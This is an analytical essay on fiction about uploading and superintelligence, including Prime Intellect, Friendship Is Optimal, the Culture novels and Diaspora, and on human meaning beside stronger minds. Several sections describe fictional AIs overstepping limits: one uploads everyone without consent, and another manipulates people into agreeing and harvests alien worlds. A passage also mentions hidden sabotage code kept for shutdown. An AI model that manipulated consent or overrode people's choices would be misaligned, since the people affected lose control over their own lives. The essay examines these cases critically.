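Caroline's case is poor as an argument about deaths. Even if she is right that everybody in Cyberspace will eventually stop being human, everybody in the old world died within about a century, so the Change has at worst postponed the same loss by hundreds or thousands of years. More people will be lost in total only because more people will have lived, and by that reasoning any growing population would be a disaster.

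She may also be wrong about "sooner or later". If each person had the same small chance of giving in during any century, nearly everyone would eventually give in. But people may get better at resisting the longer they do it. If the chance were ten per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, about four people in five would never give in. Caroline's best example is AnneMarie, who didn't simply drift into that state.

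Lawrence's last request is closer to taking a hostage than to making an argument. He is threatening to make himself another casualty of the Change, and the machine has to count him.

Caroline's original complaint about the aliens is much stronger. They lived on some four hundred worlds and together outnumbered the people on Earth at the time. Lawrence explains that his definition of "human" left them out, and that the machine saw a very small risk that they would one day endanger people. It stopped them and has refused to restart them ever since. Stopping that many lives to remove a remote danger is a terrible wrong, whether or not anyone in Cyberspace is bored. That is a reason to restart the aliens, but it justifies ending the human world only if there is no room for both, and neither Caroline nor Lawrence checks whether there is.

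They also don't ask anybody. Lawrence warns that there aren't enough resources to undo the Change and that everything will most likely lock up for ever. He goes ahead anyway, deciding for trillions of people, most of whom are by his own account glad to be rid of pain and death. Prime Intellect also made the Change without asking anyone, but Lawrence's decision is far more likely to end badly.

Williams makes a better case in the commentary than Caroline makes in the novel. He had spent time among professional card counters and noticed that winning the first million was an adventure and the second "just a grind". He argues that people enjoy completing things because it changes them, so a person who lives for ever will eventually run out of ways to grow. But the remedy he suggests is some kind of managed forgetting, which Prime Intellect could provide without destroying anything.

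Williams allows that in an "unwritten Chapter 9", Caroline and Lawrence might wake up in Cyberspace again, and the empty world would turn out to be Prime Intellect's attempt to give people what they need even when they ask for something else. *So what happend to the Transmigration?* describes a planned sequel that starts from roughly that assumption. On this reading, the Change was never reversed, and Prime Intellect has only become less inclined to do exactly what people ask.

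The novel gives good reasons to think something is wrong with Cyberspace, but very few to prefer what replaces it. The ending mostly expresses Caroline's preference for hardship, which she had held for six centuries.

### An AI that has to ask

Iceman announced *Friendship Is Optimal* on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI, and thanked the people there who had helped edit it. In the announcement, which appears alongside *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), Iceman says the story is about an "optimizer", a machine that pursues a single goal as effectively as it can.

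According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro hires a studio called Hofvarpnir to make an online game for its cartoon's unexpected adult audience. The studio's head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI researchers. For the game, she builds an AI version of Princess Celestia, a character from the cartoon, and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

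"Satisfy values" is a much better instruction than "prevent harm". Values include whatever a person cares about, and many people care about difficulty, risk and earning what they get. An AI with this goal could give Caroline opponents she might lose to. It wouldn't have to protect her from harm and then wait for her to find a way around the protection.

The phrase "through friendship and ponies" suits a children's brand, but it limits how the AI may satisfy anyone, even after the AI has grown beyond the game. It will give friends to a man who values solitude and hooves to a woman who likes having hands. It may find a version of pony life that each comes to enjoy, but it won't consider whether they would be better off as something else.

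Hanna's other safeguard is that uploading requires consent. The AI has a strong motive to seek that consent, because its goal is to satisfy people's values and it cannot do that properly for anyone who stays outside. It controls everything an upload sees and touches, but it can do only so much for somebody who sits in front of a screen for a few hours a day.

It is also very good at getting people to say yes. According to TV Tropes, it understands human psychology in detail, thinks far faster than any human, and gains enough influence over the outside world to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. The wiki's example is Lars, a reluctant character whom the machine manipulates into uploading. It could persuade such a person without lying, perhaps just by predicting which week he will be loneliest and making the offer then.

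Asking repeatedly also helps the AI, because people can take back a no but not a yes. Someone firmly opposed to uploading might refuse ninety-nine times out of a hundred. If the AI asks her every day, there is less than a three per cent chance that she will still not have uploaded after a year.

### What happens to those who refuse

The people who hold out watch civilisation slowly collapse. Even if the AI did nothing to bring this about, each upload would make the next more likely. When a town loses a few of its nurses and electricians, life there gets harder, so more people leave, and the hospital closes. Someone who was content with a body at the beginning may agree to upload ten years later because they no longer have a doctor and their children have gone, even though they haven't changed their mind about bodies.

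Other writers have explored this period in more detail than Iceman did. In Defoloce's spin-off *Always Say No*, as TV Tropes summarises it, most of the population has already gone, and the AI recruits Greg, a former American soldier, to reach people who are now willing to upload. This premise fits the AI's goal in the original story, because a human messenger whom people trust could help it upload everyone.

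Once humanity is inside the simulation, the AI has no reason to keep the Earth habitable, so it uses the planet's matter to enlarge the simulated world. Then it expands to other planets. Some have intelligent inhabitants, but its instructions are to satisfy human values, so it harvests those planets too. Hanna's consent rule doesn't protect the inhabitants, just as Lawrence's First Law didn't protect the aliens in Williams's novel.

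### What a fair choice would need

Prime Intellect moves people into Cyberspace without asking them, while Celest-A.I. keeps asking people to upload until they say yes. Celest-A.I.'s approach is clearly more respectful, because some people can put off uploading for a while and because the machine has to offer each person something they want. Consent normally gives people control over what happens to them. It is also evidence that the thing is good for them, since they presumably know their own lives. But when an AI can get almost anyone to say yes, their agreement is very little evidence that uploading is good for them, and they have much less control than they think.

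The AI would have a strong defence if it sometimes advised people to stay as they were. It would then resemble a good doctor who skilfully talks frightened patients into an operation that is in their interest, and for which they are usually grateful. But a doctor who recommended the same operation to everybody, including the healthy, would be selling operations. The uploads' gratitude is weak evidence that uploading was in their interest, because the AI controls everything that happens to them and can make them grateful.

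The choice to stay biological would be fair only if those who stayed could still live decently. A machine that can take planets apart could run farms, clinics and power stations for them with a tiny share of its resources, but it couldn't replace their neighbours. If a billion people freely decide to go, those left behind lose friends though nobody has wronged them, and fairness can't require the others to stay. But the AI could help the remaining people move together into real towns, and let uploads visit them in robot bodies, as Egan's citizens do in Atlanta.

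A refusal would also have to last. If the AI asked the woman in the earlier example once every ten years, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of still being outside after fifty years. To get some idea of what she was turning down, she should be able to try the simulated world with her body kept safe and come back if she disliked it. She would also need protection from the AI's skill at persuasion. A second AI could argue for staying outside, but her decision might then depend on which machine argued better. It would probably be safer for the first AI to answer her questions honestly and otherwise leave the subject alone.

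Prime Intellect couldn't offer a choice like this, because the First Law forbids it to let people grow old and die. Hanna's rule would permit all of these conditions, but her machine doesn't provide them because each would reduce the number of uploads, and the rule requires consent without specifying how to get it. Lawrence and Hanna both treated consent as a restriction on a goal that conflicted with it. Prime Intellect put the goal above the restriction, while Celest-A.I. kept to the restriction and still uploaded everyone. It might have helped if the goal itself had included preserving people's ability to refuse.

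### Utopia or disaster

*Friendship Is Optimal* has a devoted following. The novella fell short of one small press's fifty-thousand-word minimum for a printed book, but fans had written so many stories in the same setting that the press published an anthology instead (*Ponyfeather Publishing Release*, 2021). Readers have never agreed on whether the setting is a paradise. According to TV Tropes, some had to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

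The readers who would like to live there have a reasonable case. Nobody inside dies, goes hungry or lacks friends. The AI attends to what each person values, so the residents avoid the emptiness that torments Caroline. Looking like a pony seems a minor drawback, particularly to people who already like the cartoon.

Others are horrified by how people get there and by the fact that they can never correct the slightly careless line in a game's design that fixed the form of all human life. Many don't want to be ponies, and some would object to living in any simulation, however pleasant, as the philosopher Robert Nozick expected most people to do when he imagined a machine that could supply any experience.

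A forum post also called *Friendship is Optimal*, from the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting with its own superintelligence, favours much tighter rules on consent and some ethical limits. But it notes that most of humanity survives as minds recognisably descended from the originals, and even has its values satisfied. It describes these people as "absurdly" lucky compared with everyone else who tinkers with building gods, especially since others in the story were trying to build their own.

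As with Arnold and Stross on *Accelerando*, much of this disagreement is about what to compare the story with. Celest-A.I. is a marvel compared with an AI that kills everyone, but a catastrophe compared with one that Hanna might have built with another year's thought, because changing a few words would have let people choose their own bodies.

Both comparisons leave out the aliens. If just one of the planets that the AI harvests had as many inhabitants as Earth, then it has killed about as many people as it uploaded, and it goes on to harvest more. A reader who thinks these lives count can call the outcome a disaster, whatever they think of the uploads' lives as ponies. The uploads can't easily judge this for themselves, because they live inside the machine that did the killing and depend on it for what they know about the outside world.

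## What decides whether people stay biological, upload or disappear

Most people end up as software in *Diaspora*, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and *Friendship Is Optimal*, but the number of uploads at the end of a story is very weak evidence of why people uploaded. In *Diaspora*, they or their ancestors mostly chose it, over several centuries. Prime Intellect uploaded people without seeking their consent, and Celest-A.I. kept asking until people agreed.

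### Wanting to upload and needing to

Whether people would prefer to upload if they had a free choice is a separate question from whether they could survive without uploading, though readers of these books often confuse the two. The fleshers in *Diaspora* lived alongside the polises for about nine hundred years before the gamma-ray burst. By then most of humanity was already software, and the fleshers were doing well enough. The burst proved that they were in danger, but it was no evidence of what anyone preferred.

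The number of people who upload doesn't always show how many wanted to. Suppose thirty people in a town of a hundred would like to be software and seventy would rather not. If staying biological is safe, thirty upload. If everybody knows that staying means death, nearly all of them upload, whatever they would otherwise prefer. Refusals can mislead too, because someone might find life in a polis very attractive and still refuse because they think the scan would kill them.

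*Accelerando* fits neither claim well. By Stross's figures, only a small minority have uploaded by the sixth decade, so most people evidently can't or don't want to. Uploading also doesn't save the people who do it.

### Danger and competition

Physical danger is a reason to keep a copy of one's mind, but not in itself a reason to live as software. People on Masaq' can make a backup and keep living in a body. Danger decides who survives in *Diaspora* because the fleshers had no copies and all lived on one planet. Living as software has its own dangers. Stross's creditors can seize a debtor's mind, and in Banks's hells somebody else controls the computer.

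Competition for matter and energy threatens both biological people and uploads. In *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, an article on *Accelerando*, Marszalski points out that economists have always started from scarcity and the needs of biological humans. In the novel, Economics 2.0 still involves scarcity but no longer needs humans.

*The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) describes the Culture's people as free of resource constraints, limited only by the need for others' consent. They have plenty partly because they customarily have one child each. A population that grows fast enough will exhaust any amount of matter. Uploads who doubled their numbers every year would outgrow a galaxy of a hundred billion solar systems thirty-seven years after filling the first. Custom and competition are therefore not independent causes, since customs about having children affect how much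 people must compete for resources.

### What the strongest minds want

Where some minds are far stronger than everyone else, their aims usually settle the outcome. The superintelligences in the Culture novels and *Friendship Is Optimal* all take an interest in human happiness, have matter to spare and require consent before an upload. Yet people mostly keep their bodies in the Culture and become ponies in *Friendship Is Optimal*. This is because the Minds don't much care what form people take, whereas Celest-A.I. can fully achieve its goal only with people inside its simulation. To predict what will happen to people's bodies, one has to know whether an AI has a particular kind of life in mind for them, as well as whether it is kind.

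The strongest minds also determine how much people lose by being second best. In an interview on his website, *In conversation with David Conyers*, Iain Banks says he considered filling the Culture with cyborgs and uploads. He decided that machines built from scratch "would always do that stuff better", so humans would try everything for a while and then mostly go back to being recognisably human.

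In Stross's *Accelerando*, as in Banks's Culture novels, an uploaded human is a poor substitute for a mind designed for the job. But Stross's uploads have to pay for their processors, so losing the competition ruins them. A Culture citizen who uploads and finds that a Mind is still cleverer loses nothing, and can go home to an Orbital where the Mind still maintains the air supply. Banks's explanation for why people return to bodies therefore works only if somebody looks after them once they do.

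### Custom and consent

Custom can be decisive, but only among the options that the other causes leave open. Heath argues that Banks puts changes in culture before changes in technology. The Culture's attitude to uploading is a good example, because the fashion has changed several times even though the technology has been available throughout.

In *Diaspora*, each group keeps to its own way of life out of custom. In the forum discussion of the novel, stevebowers finds it unsurprising that the fleshers oppose uploading, since their ancestors declined to do it centuries earlier. The citizens' preference for software is just as unsurprising, since most of them grew up among it and find bodies confining. Hardly anyone in either group has tried both ways of life, so neither group's opinion of the other way is worth much.

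Consent protects people only if the stronger side respects a refusal and refusing doesn't leave them too much worse off. Konishi's citizens can easily respect a refusal, as they gain little by uploading a flesher who wants to be left alone. Prime Intellect and Celest-A.I. both have goals that a refusal would frustrate. Consent therefore has a large effect only when the strongest minds already want people to choose freely.

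### Whether people can go back

Whether uploads can return to a body greatly affects how many people stay biological. Leaving aside births and deaths, if one per cent of people with bodies upload every year and nobody comes back, about 37 per cent are still biological after a century and less than one per cent after five centuries. If people upload at the same rate but four per cent of those in software take up a body again each year, the population settles with four-fifths of its people in bodies.

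If people can upload but not return, the biological population can eventually disappear even if most people find uploading unappealing in any given year. The Culture's fashions for living as software could pass only because its people can go back to biological bodies.

Egan's *Incandescence* (2008) takes this furthest. Its characters belong to the Amalgam, a civilisation spread around the galaxy's disc, and travel between the stars as data. At the start, Rakesh has spent ninety-six years in a node, a few cubic metres of processor in space, where he and his friends appear to be sitting above a jungle. He descends from biological humans but, as Australian Book Review notes, chooses to live as software most of the time. His friend Parantham can trace her ancestry back through fourteen generations of created minds. According to a review on Curled Up, people born in software can take physical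 bodies like anyone else, though they have no original body to return to.

In the Amalgam, the choice between staying biological and uploading no longer divides people into kinds. When a stranger named Lahl asks Rakesh whether he is a child of DNA, he takes offence and says this is a strange way to classify people. Lahl herself recently had a body for a few days, when she took a short cut through a network owned by the Aloof, aliens who refuse all communication, and they embodied her so she could examine a meteor.

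People who travel this freely must trust whoever handles their data. Lahl crossed without encryption, so the Aloof could have copied or altered her. She says she believes she is intact, but adds, "Though I would think that, wouldn't I?" A change to her mind might have removed her ability to notice it. Backups help only if somebody compares them with the person who arrives.

In Doctorow and Stross's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), about a billion people remain on Earth after what Michigan Public's review, *You Don't Have To Be A 'Nerd,' But It Helps* (2012), calls the "Big Upload". The uploads live in the cloud, a swarm of computers made from the rest of the inner solar system. Newcomb (2012), opening an online discussion with the two novelists in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, quoted a blurb in which most people on Earth are happy with their lot and the unhappy ones have emigrated.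 The population is therefore content partly because its unhappy members left. Those who remain also have some say over what they accept from the cloud. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a Welsh potter named Huw Jones is summoned to a jury that decides which of the posthumans' gifts are too dangerous to keep.

Then a planning committee in the cloud considers a proposal to turn the Earth into computers and upload every creature that has a nervous system, whether it agrees or not. Supporters predict that people will be grateful once they notice how much better off they are. The committee has banned downloading, so uploads who would rather live on Earth can't go back. Huw's mother opposes the plan, but she doesn't wait for consent either. She saws off the top of Huw's skull and uploads Huw by force because she wants Huw to testify against the plan.

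The cloud hardly needs the extra room, because according to the novel, junk such as old versions of people's personalities fills all but a tiny fraction of its capacity. Part of the pressure to demolish the Earth comes from a religious faction that wants to upload everybody to recruit them.

Huw's many copies are an odd test of preference, because they all begin from the same scan. The software running them reports that ninety-eight per cent of the others have killed themselves, but one copy tells the committee that getting rid of her brain was the most important thing that ever happened to her. She then turns out to have malware that is eroding her values, and an upload's enthusiasm is good evidence only if nobody has tampered with the upload.

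A far stronger alien civilisation, the Authority, has the final say, because it is deciding whether to exterminate humanity as a danger to the galaxy. It judges the people on Earth and the uploads together, and spares them on condition that they behave. Afterwards Huw goes home in a new body that aches and needs reading glasses, though part of its brain is machinery that an enemy soon hacks. Huw's partner, Bonnie, comes too, in a heavily upgraded body, and regards the stay as a kind of holiday. Because people can again move between biological and uploaded life, the two can live in the same house without agreeing on which is better.

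### Several causes change at once

| Work | Physical danger | Competition for matter | Aims of the strongest minds | Custom | Consent to uploading | Way back to a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture novels | Low, with backups | Slight | People should live as they like | Favours bodies, for now | Expected | Open |
| *Diaspora* | Extreme for fleshers | Slight | No ruling minds | Splits fleshers from citizens | Expected, but ignored in the emergency | Robot bodies |
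| *Accelerando* | Low at first | Severe | Growth, with indifference to people | Divided | Usual, except for the resimulated | Open to those who can pay |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Almost none after the Change | None among people | No harm to humans | Favoured bodies, but was overruled | Not sought | Closed until the ending |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Grows for those outside | The AI takes everything | Satisfied values, with ponies | Favours bodies at first | Required, but engineered | Closed |
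| *Incandescence* | Low, with backups | Slight | The Aloof want to be left alone | Accepts either | Taken for granted | Routine |
| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | Low until the judgement | The cloud wants the Earth | The Authority wants a safe galaxy | Favours bodies on Earth | Overridden by both sides | Open, then banned, then open |

The table can't show whether the Culture's people owe their good fortune to their bodies, or whether the citizens in *Diaspora* survive because they are software. That would take two worlds alike in everything else, and no two rows come close. The Culture and *Diaspora* differ in danger and custom, and only the Culture has Minds. Even if each of the six causes could take just two values, there would be sixty-four combinations, more than seven books can cover.

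Comparisons within a single book are more useful because the characters share a world. In *Accelerando*, one version of Amber travels as software while the other stays at home with a body, and both end up bankrupt. In *Diaspora*, the gleisners and the fleshers both have bodies, but only the fleshers are nearly wiped out. In both books, circumstances explain these outcomes better than the difference between body and software does.

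Whether a mind is biological or software still has some effect, because it changes how strongly the other causes act. Software is easy to copy, which protects people from accidents but also lets them multiply until they run short of processors. It is fast, which helps in an emergency, and it is open to anyone with the right access. Uploading therefore makes people safer if the main threat is radiation, but it can make them less safe if the main threat is whoever runs the computer.

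### Changing one thing in each novel

If the Culture's Minds had no concern for people, they would probably leave, as the "perfect" AIs in *Look to Windward* do. Machines too simple to be conscious could keep the Orbitals working, but somebody would still have to supervise these rings, which hold fifty billion people each, and defend them against civilisations whose own AIs had stayed. According to Banks's essay, the first ships and habitats banded together because they needed one another's support to stay independent of the states and companies they came from. People can defend their independence this way against other people, but people in bodies would be far too slow to fight a fleet run by superintelligences. Some people would have to upload, speed themselves up and enlarge their minds to take over the Minds' work.

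The most likely change is therefore that the Culture would gain a large and powerful class of uploads, many of whom would have preferred to stay biological. Most people might still live in bodies, protected by the uploads. If the indifferent Minds stayed and wanted the Orbitals for themselves, the outcome would be much worse, and closer to what happens to the inner planets in *Accelerando*.

Most people in *Diaspora* were already software before the gamma-ray burst, so most would still be software without it. But the fleshers would probably have survived for many more centuries, and refusing to upload would look like a minority taste instead of a fatal mistake. They might slowly have lost people to the polises, but they could survive a steady loss. If a tenth of every generation left before having children, the rest could replace them by averaging about 2.2 children per couple.

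Removing the burst would save the fleshers for a time but put everyone at greater risk later. The burst leads Carter-Zimmerman to send a thousand copies of itself to the stars, where they find the Transmuters' warning of a far greater disaster. Without the burst, the citizens might have stayed at home with their mathematics until that disaster killed them and the fleshers. The gleisners were planning their own expedition and might have found the warning anyway, but their sixty-three ships would have had a much smaller chance of finding it than the thousand copies.

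In *Accelerando*, enforceable property rights would most likely keep humanity from disappearing, provided people also limited how fast they copied themselves. Enforcing a claim against much cleverer minds would be hard, but *The Rapture of the Nerds* suggests one way to do it. A character called Ade passes on a rumour that the old world government hid sabotage in the cloud's basic software during its early growth, in case anyone ever needed to shut it down. Ade doesn't believe it, but he thinks the uploads may be just unsure enough to follow the proper legal procedures before they take the Earth. A threat like that would protect people only until the uploads learned how to remove it.

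A benevolent ruler could enforce the same claims without a threat of sabotage, and would probably also keep people alive. But whether they kept their bodies would depend on the kind of benevolence. A ruler like the Minds would let them choose, while one like Celest-A.I. would persuade them all to upload.

Owning property would give people more say in that decision, and in the novel billions of owners reject the new technology even while it makes others rich. If their land and sunlight were secure, a large part of humanity would probably still have bodies at the end of the century, even if they let machines do much of their thinking.

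## Meaning and status: can a life matter when other minds do everything better?

Secure property would let people keep their homes and choose their own form, but it wouldn't give them anything that needed doing. In his essay on the Culture, Banks writes that humans free of hunger, disease and the fear of attack would still find it slightly empty merely to enjoy themselves. They need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful".

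Most citizens are useful only indirectly, because Contact is small by the Culture's standards and the average person rarely meets one of its ships. Contact studies less advanced societies and, where it thinks it can do good, openly or secretly changes the course of their history. Although they pay no tax, the citizens at home have about the same part in this work as taxpayers have in their country's foreign aid.

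In an interview published by Strange Horizons in 2014, Banks acknowledged that the Culture at its worst resembles "the lady of the manor" taking baskets of bread to the villagers. He thought this was still better than nothing. The lady's family may have helped to make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture usually tries to repair situations it did nothing to cause. He also called Subliming a selfish act, because a civilisation that leaves the physical universe can no longer improve it.

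The Culture sometimes causes the damage itself. In *Look to Windward*, its meddling starts a civil war among the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, and millions die. Banks explains in *LOOK TO WINDWARD was published in 2000*, a page on his official website, that Contact was trying to get its result with as little effort as possible and went a bit too far. A citizen of the Culture could have felt vicariously useful to the Chelgrians until the first massacre, so feeling useful is poor evidence of being useful, even when the work is real.

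### Yudkowsky's case against the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks Contact could not give people a purpose even if it never made a mistake. His *Amputation of Destiny* starts from a passage in *Consider Phlebas* where Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless", and that good works are the only justification for its people's pleasant lives.

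1. The Minds don't need the humans.
2. Humans need to be needed, because of the emotions they inherited.
3. The Culture tries to meet this need with good works.
4. A Mind could do any of those works better and faster than a person.
5. Good works therefore can't justify a human life in the Culture, and a small part that somebody hands out to make a person feel useful won't do it either.

Yudkowsky compares the Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's story, four children help to defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children contribute little. Aslan takes the role of main character from the children, as the Minds do from the humans in the Culture.

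Yudkowsky also objects to the word "justification". He argues that life in the Culture needs no excuse if it is good enough, and that the Culture should change it if it isn't. Relieving suffering can't be the point of life, because the job may end, and he asks, "What happens when you run out of victims?" The essay mentions tens of thousands of species in Banks's galaxy that might develop space travel, so helping one of them through safely each year would keep Contact busy for longer than the Culture has existed. Even so, it is uncomfortable to rely on a purpose that lasts only as long as other people are suffering.

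A defender of the Culture can accept much of this but deny the third step. Its people have friends, children, games and four centuries to learn things, and most seem to like their lives. On this view, Contact adds something to lives that were already worth living. Banks himself seems to have moved toward this view, since a life without good works is unjustified in the 1987 novel but only "slightly empty" in the 1994 essay.

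The move from the fourth step to the fifth needs more care. Most people who work today could be replaced by somebody better, but that doesn't make their work pointless. A village doctor may be far from the best in the country, but the best are busy elsewhere, and without her the village would have no doctor. The Minds, however, have attention to spare. Suppose a Mind working alone could end a war in a month and a human envoy would need a year. If the envoy gets the job, the war lasts eleven months longer, and people die in those months so that the envoy can have a sense of purpose. Yudkowsky is therefore right about work where only the result counts.

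A person can still matter at a task machines do better if other people care who does it. In *The Player of Games*, the empire of Azad chooses its rulers through a very complicated board game, and the Culture sends Gurgeh, a human, to play it. A Mind would have played better, but defeat by a machine would have meant little to the Azadians, so the Minds needed Gurgeh. When he beats the emperor, the empire falls apart.

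### Would it help to send the Minds away?

Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences away from human-level people who are trying to make something of their lives. Early on, people might still build a very powerful machine, but one without experiences, so that it wouldn't be another character in the story. Existing people could then gradually grow more intelligent, at whatever pace made for a good life, until they were Minds themselves and could decide what sort of galaxy to create. New people could start out with emotions that left them untroubled by stronger neighbours.

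Some of the readers who replied wanted the Minds to stay. One argued that ambitious humans have repeatedly wrecked societies that suited nearly everyone else, and that the Minds are there to prevent this. A machine without experiences could presumably do the same policing. But if it can do everything better than people, it makes their efforts just as unnecessary as a Mind would. It might spare them the feeling of being outshone, since few people feel inferior to a calculator. Yudkowsky's first remedy therefore does more for people's pride than for their usefulness, unless the machine also leaves them things to do.

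A reader called Zubon objected to the plan to let people grow, pointing out that among six billion people, at least one would want to become a Mind immediately and would then make everybody else superfluous. Yudkowsky answered that people who grow too fast could live separately or be run more slowly. If one person wants to double their abilities every year and another every ten years, running the first at a tenth of the speed makes both grow at the same rate in calendar time.

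But slowing people down would make friendships hard to keep, because the fast grower would live through one year while the neighbour lived through ten. Another reader objected that everyone would want to run as fast as possible, because someone who skips a thousand years to reach the age of Minds loses a thousand years of being human. The slowed person could still have those years later, but by then their old friends would be very different people.

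Changing people's emotions would avoid the race for status. One reader proposed creating large numbers of new people who don't care much about status, so that every existing human could be exceptional in some community. Superintelligences would stage adventures in which the human saves the world and befriends real digital people, who would be designed not to resent learning that the danger was staged. These people might lead happy lives, but it is disturbing to create them partly so that they will be impressed, and the hero would have reason to doubt their admiration.

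Robin Hanson, an economist, complained that Yudkowsky was only reporting intuitions that most people don't share. Yudkowsky replied that an argument about what people ultimately value can't do much more than describe the alternatives vividly and see which they prefer. That is reasonable, but readers who tried it disagreed. One, called luzr, was happy to have more powerful minds around and asked why it should matter, since "I will not be the main character of the story anyway". This seems to me the best reply in the discussion, but it settles less than luzr supposed. Most people are already overshadowed by presidents and geniuses, but others still depend on their work as nurses or bus drivers.

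### Heath on having too much freedom

Heath reaches a similar worry by considering what a culture is for. Until now, every society has had to feed people, defend itself and bring up children, and its values have had to fit those tasks. For example, a society under constant attack admires soldiers, and one with factories admires punctuality. In Banks's future, technology does all these tasks, so values no longer have to fit them. Cultures then compete only on how well they spread, and the Culture wins because it spreads most easily.

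The same freedom makes life difficult for individuals. People once got their identity from the family, sex and station they were born into. Modern people get more of it from their choices, but they still choose within limits, such as their talents and the need to earn a living. A citizen of the Culture can change sex, learn anything and live as long as they like, so Heath thinks they have no basis for choosing one path over another. Work has become a hobby, and Heath thinks hobbies are fun but can't give a life meaning, because a person could stop at any time and it would make no difference.

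According to Heath, people in modern societies deal with this problem in two main ways. Some take up a traditional identity, for example by joining a fundamentalist religion. Others make freedom itself their highest value and try to spread it to everyone else, as Contact does. Contact gives the Culture its purpose and also makes other societies more like the Culture, which is how the Culture reproduces.

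Heath uses this to explain why the Culture fought so hard against the Idirans, a religious empire, in a war that caused 851.4 billion casualties. Neither side threatened to exterminate the other, but defeat would have destroyed the belief that gave the losers their purpose. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, doesn't share the Idirans' faith, but he fights for them because he thinks their lives have a seriousness that the Culture turns into a joke.

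This is a convincing account of why the Culture spreads. Heath goes further and concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself, which doesn't follow. Cooking also spread from one society to another, as Heath mentions, and it did so because it was good for people. One of Heath's readers objected that by this standard every culture exists only to copy itself. Banks writes that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature versions of the Culture or to lure away their most talented people. Heath would probably call that self-deception, but Contact does sometimes hold back, as when it decides to leave the Earth alone in *The State of the Art*.

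Another problem with the argument about hobbies is that it applies equally to marriages and choirs. Nobody has to marry or join a choir, but leaving after thirty years makes a great difference to other people, because they have come to rely on whoever leaves. People in the Culture also have parents, friends and tastes they didn't pick, and these shape what they choose. QiRia, the Culture's oldest citizen, doesn't seem to need a reason to be fascinated by sound.

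Banks says that asking for the meaning of life makes no sense without some religious framework, and that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not". This answers the lack of a cosmic purpose fairly well, but it works less well for feeling useless, because usefulness depends on other people's needs, which nobody can make up for themselves.

### A mountain that others reach by air

The best answer comes in a conversation Banks wrote between a composer and a machine, quoted in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, a collection of passages copied out by readers. Ziller is a famous Chelgrian composer living in exile on the Orbital of Masaq', whose Hub could write music in his style that nobody could tell from the original. He asks the Hub what the point is of him or anybody else writing a symphony.

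The Hub first replies that the composer gets the feeling of achievement. Ziller tells it to leave that aside and think of the audience. The Hub says the audience would know that one of their own species wrote the music. Ziller asks what would happen if they weren't told, or didn't care. The Hub answers that if nobody told them, somebody is hiding information from them, and if they didn't care, they would be unlike any group of humans it has ever met.

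The Hub then compares Ziller to a mountaineer. People spend days in pain and danger to reach a summit, only to find others picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too if they only wanted the view. "It is the struggle that they crave", says the Hub. It adds that good manners require the picnickers to share their food and express awe at the climb, and that landing on a summit while people are struggling towards it is considered rather rude.

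The comparison works for anything people do partly for the sake of doing it. But if a doctor wants patients to recover, or an engineer wants a town to have clean water, a machine that does it first has achieved what they wanted. They may still feel a loss, and it would be unkind to laugh at them for it, but a doctor who wished the cure had never existed would be putting the job before the patients. People who work for a result have to find something else to do when a machine achieves it, and the Hub doesn't tell them what in its advice.

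A symphony is somewhere in between, because it also matters to its listeners. In the novel, the listeners side with the Hub. Seats for the first performance of Ziller's new symphony are so scarce that people trade extraordinary favours for them, and characters joke that they have reinvented money. Anyone could hear a perfect reproduction at home, and the Hub could write them something just as good, but they want to be in the hall with Ziller.

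Banks told Strange Horizons that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling. They don't do it to impress rivals or possible lovers, since they know that "almost any Mind could do it better". But the crowd at Ziller's concert is plainly impressed, which suggests that Banks underrated his own characters.

### Games and promises

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world would spend their time playing games, and Heath cites Suits as a guide to life in the Culture. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a rule against it because without the rule there would be no golf. Climbing Ziller's mountain on foot is a game in this sense, and so is building a house by hand when a machine would supply one on request.

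Suits argues that once people have everything they need, they no longer do anything only for its result, and what remains is play. On this view, games are the most serious thing there is, because they are what all the useful work was for. But the Grasshopper, who defends this view in Suits's book, imagines telling people that everything they do is really a game, and concludes that many of them would then think their lives weren't worth living. They would have to persuade themselves that their work was needed, for example that somebody needed the house they were building.

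Yudkowsky shares the doubt, and complains that the Culture's games lack lasting consequences that become part of a person's life story. But games can have such consequences for the players, even when losing changes nothing for the rest of the world. On Masaq', people who do dangerous sports without a backup can die for good, and a long rivalry over a board game may be one of the closest relationships two people ever have.

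Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores how far the loss of purpose could go. Bostrom calls losing one's job to a machine shallow redundancy, because people still have plenty to do at home. Under deep redundancy, they lose the reasons for doing much of that too. Someone who exercises to stay fit could take a more effective drug instead, and someone who studies to gain knowledge could have it put straight into their brain. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would do more for their child.

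One remedy Bostrom considers is taking on purposes that a person must fulfil by their own efforts, as a player does in a game. Tradition and relationships also provide such purposes. If a dying woman asks her grandson to sing at her funeral, a machine with a better voice can't do it for him, because she asked for him. These purposes are as real in a world full of superintelligences as they are now. They explain "being needed" better than Yudkowsky's argument does, because the need is for a particular person rather than the best performer.

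These purposes do depend on what other people want. If the grandmother would be just as happy with the machine, the purpose is gone. In the Hub's experience people always care who made a thing, but most of the people it has known grew up in the Culture, and that custom can change.

### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests whether what gives life meaning has to be real. A person floats in a tank while electrodes supply experiences they have chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and they believe it is all happening. Nozick argued that people would refuse to enter the tank because they want to do things, not only feel as if they were doing them. He argued that they also want to be a certain kind of person, such as someone brave or kind, and a person floating in a tank is neither.

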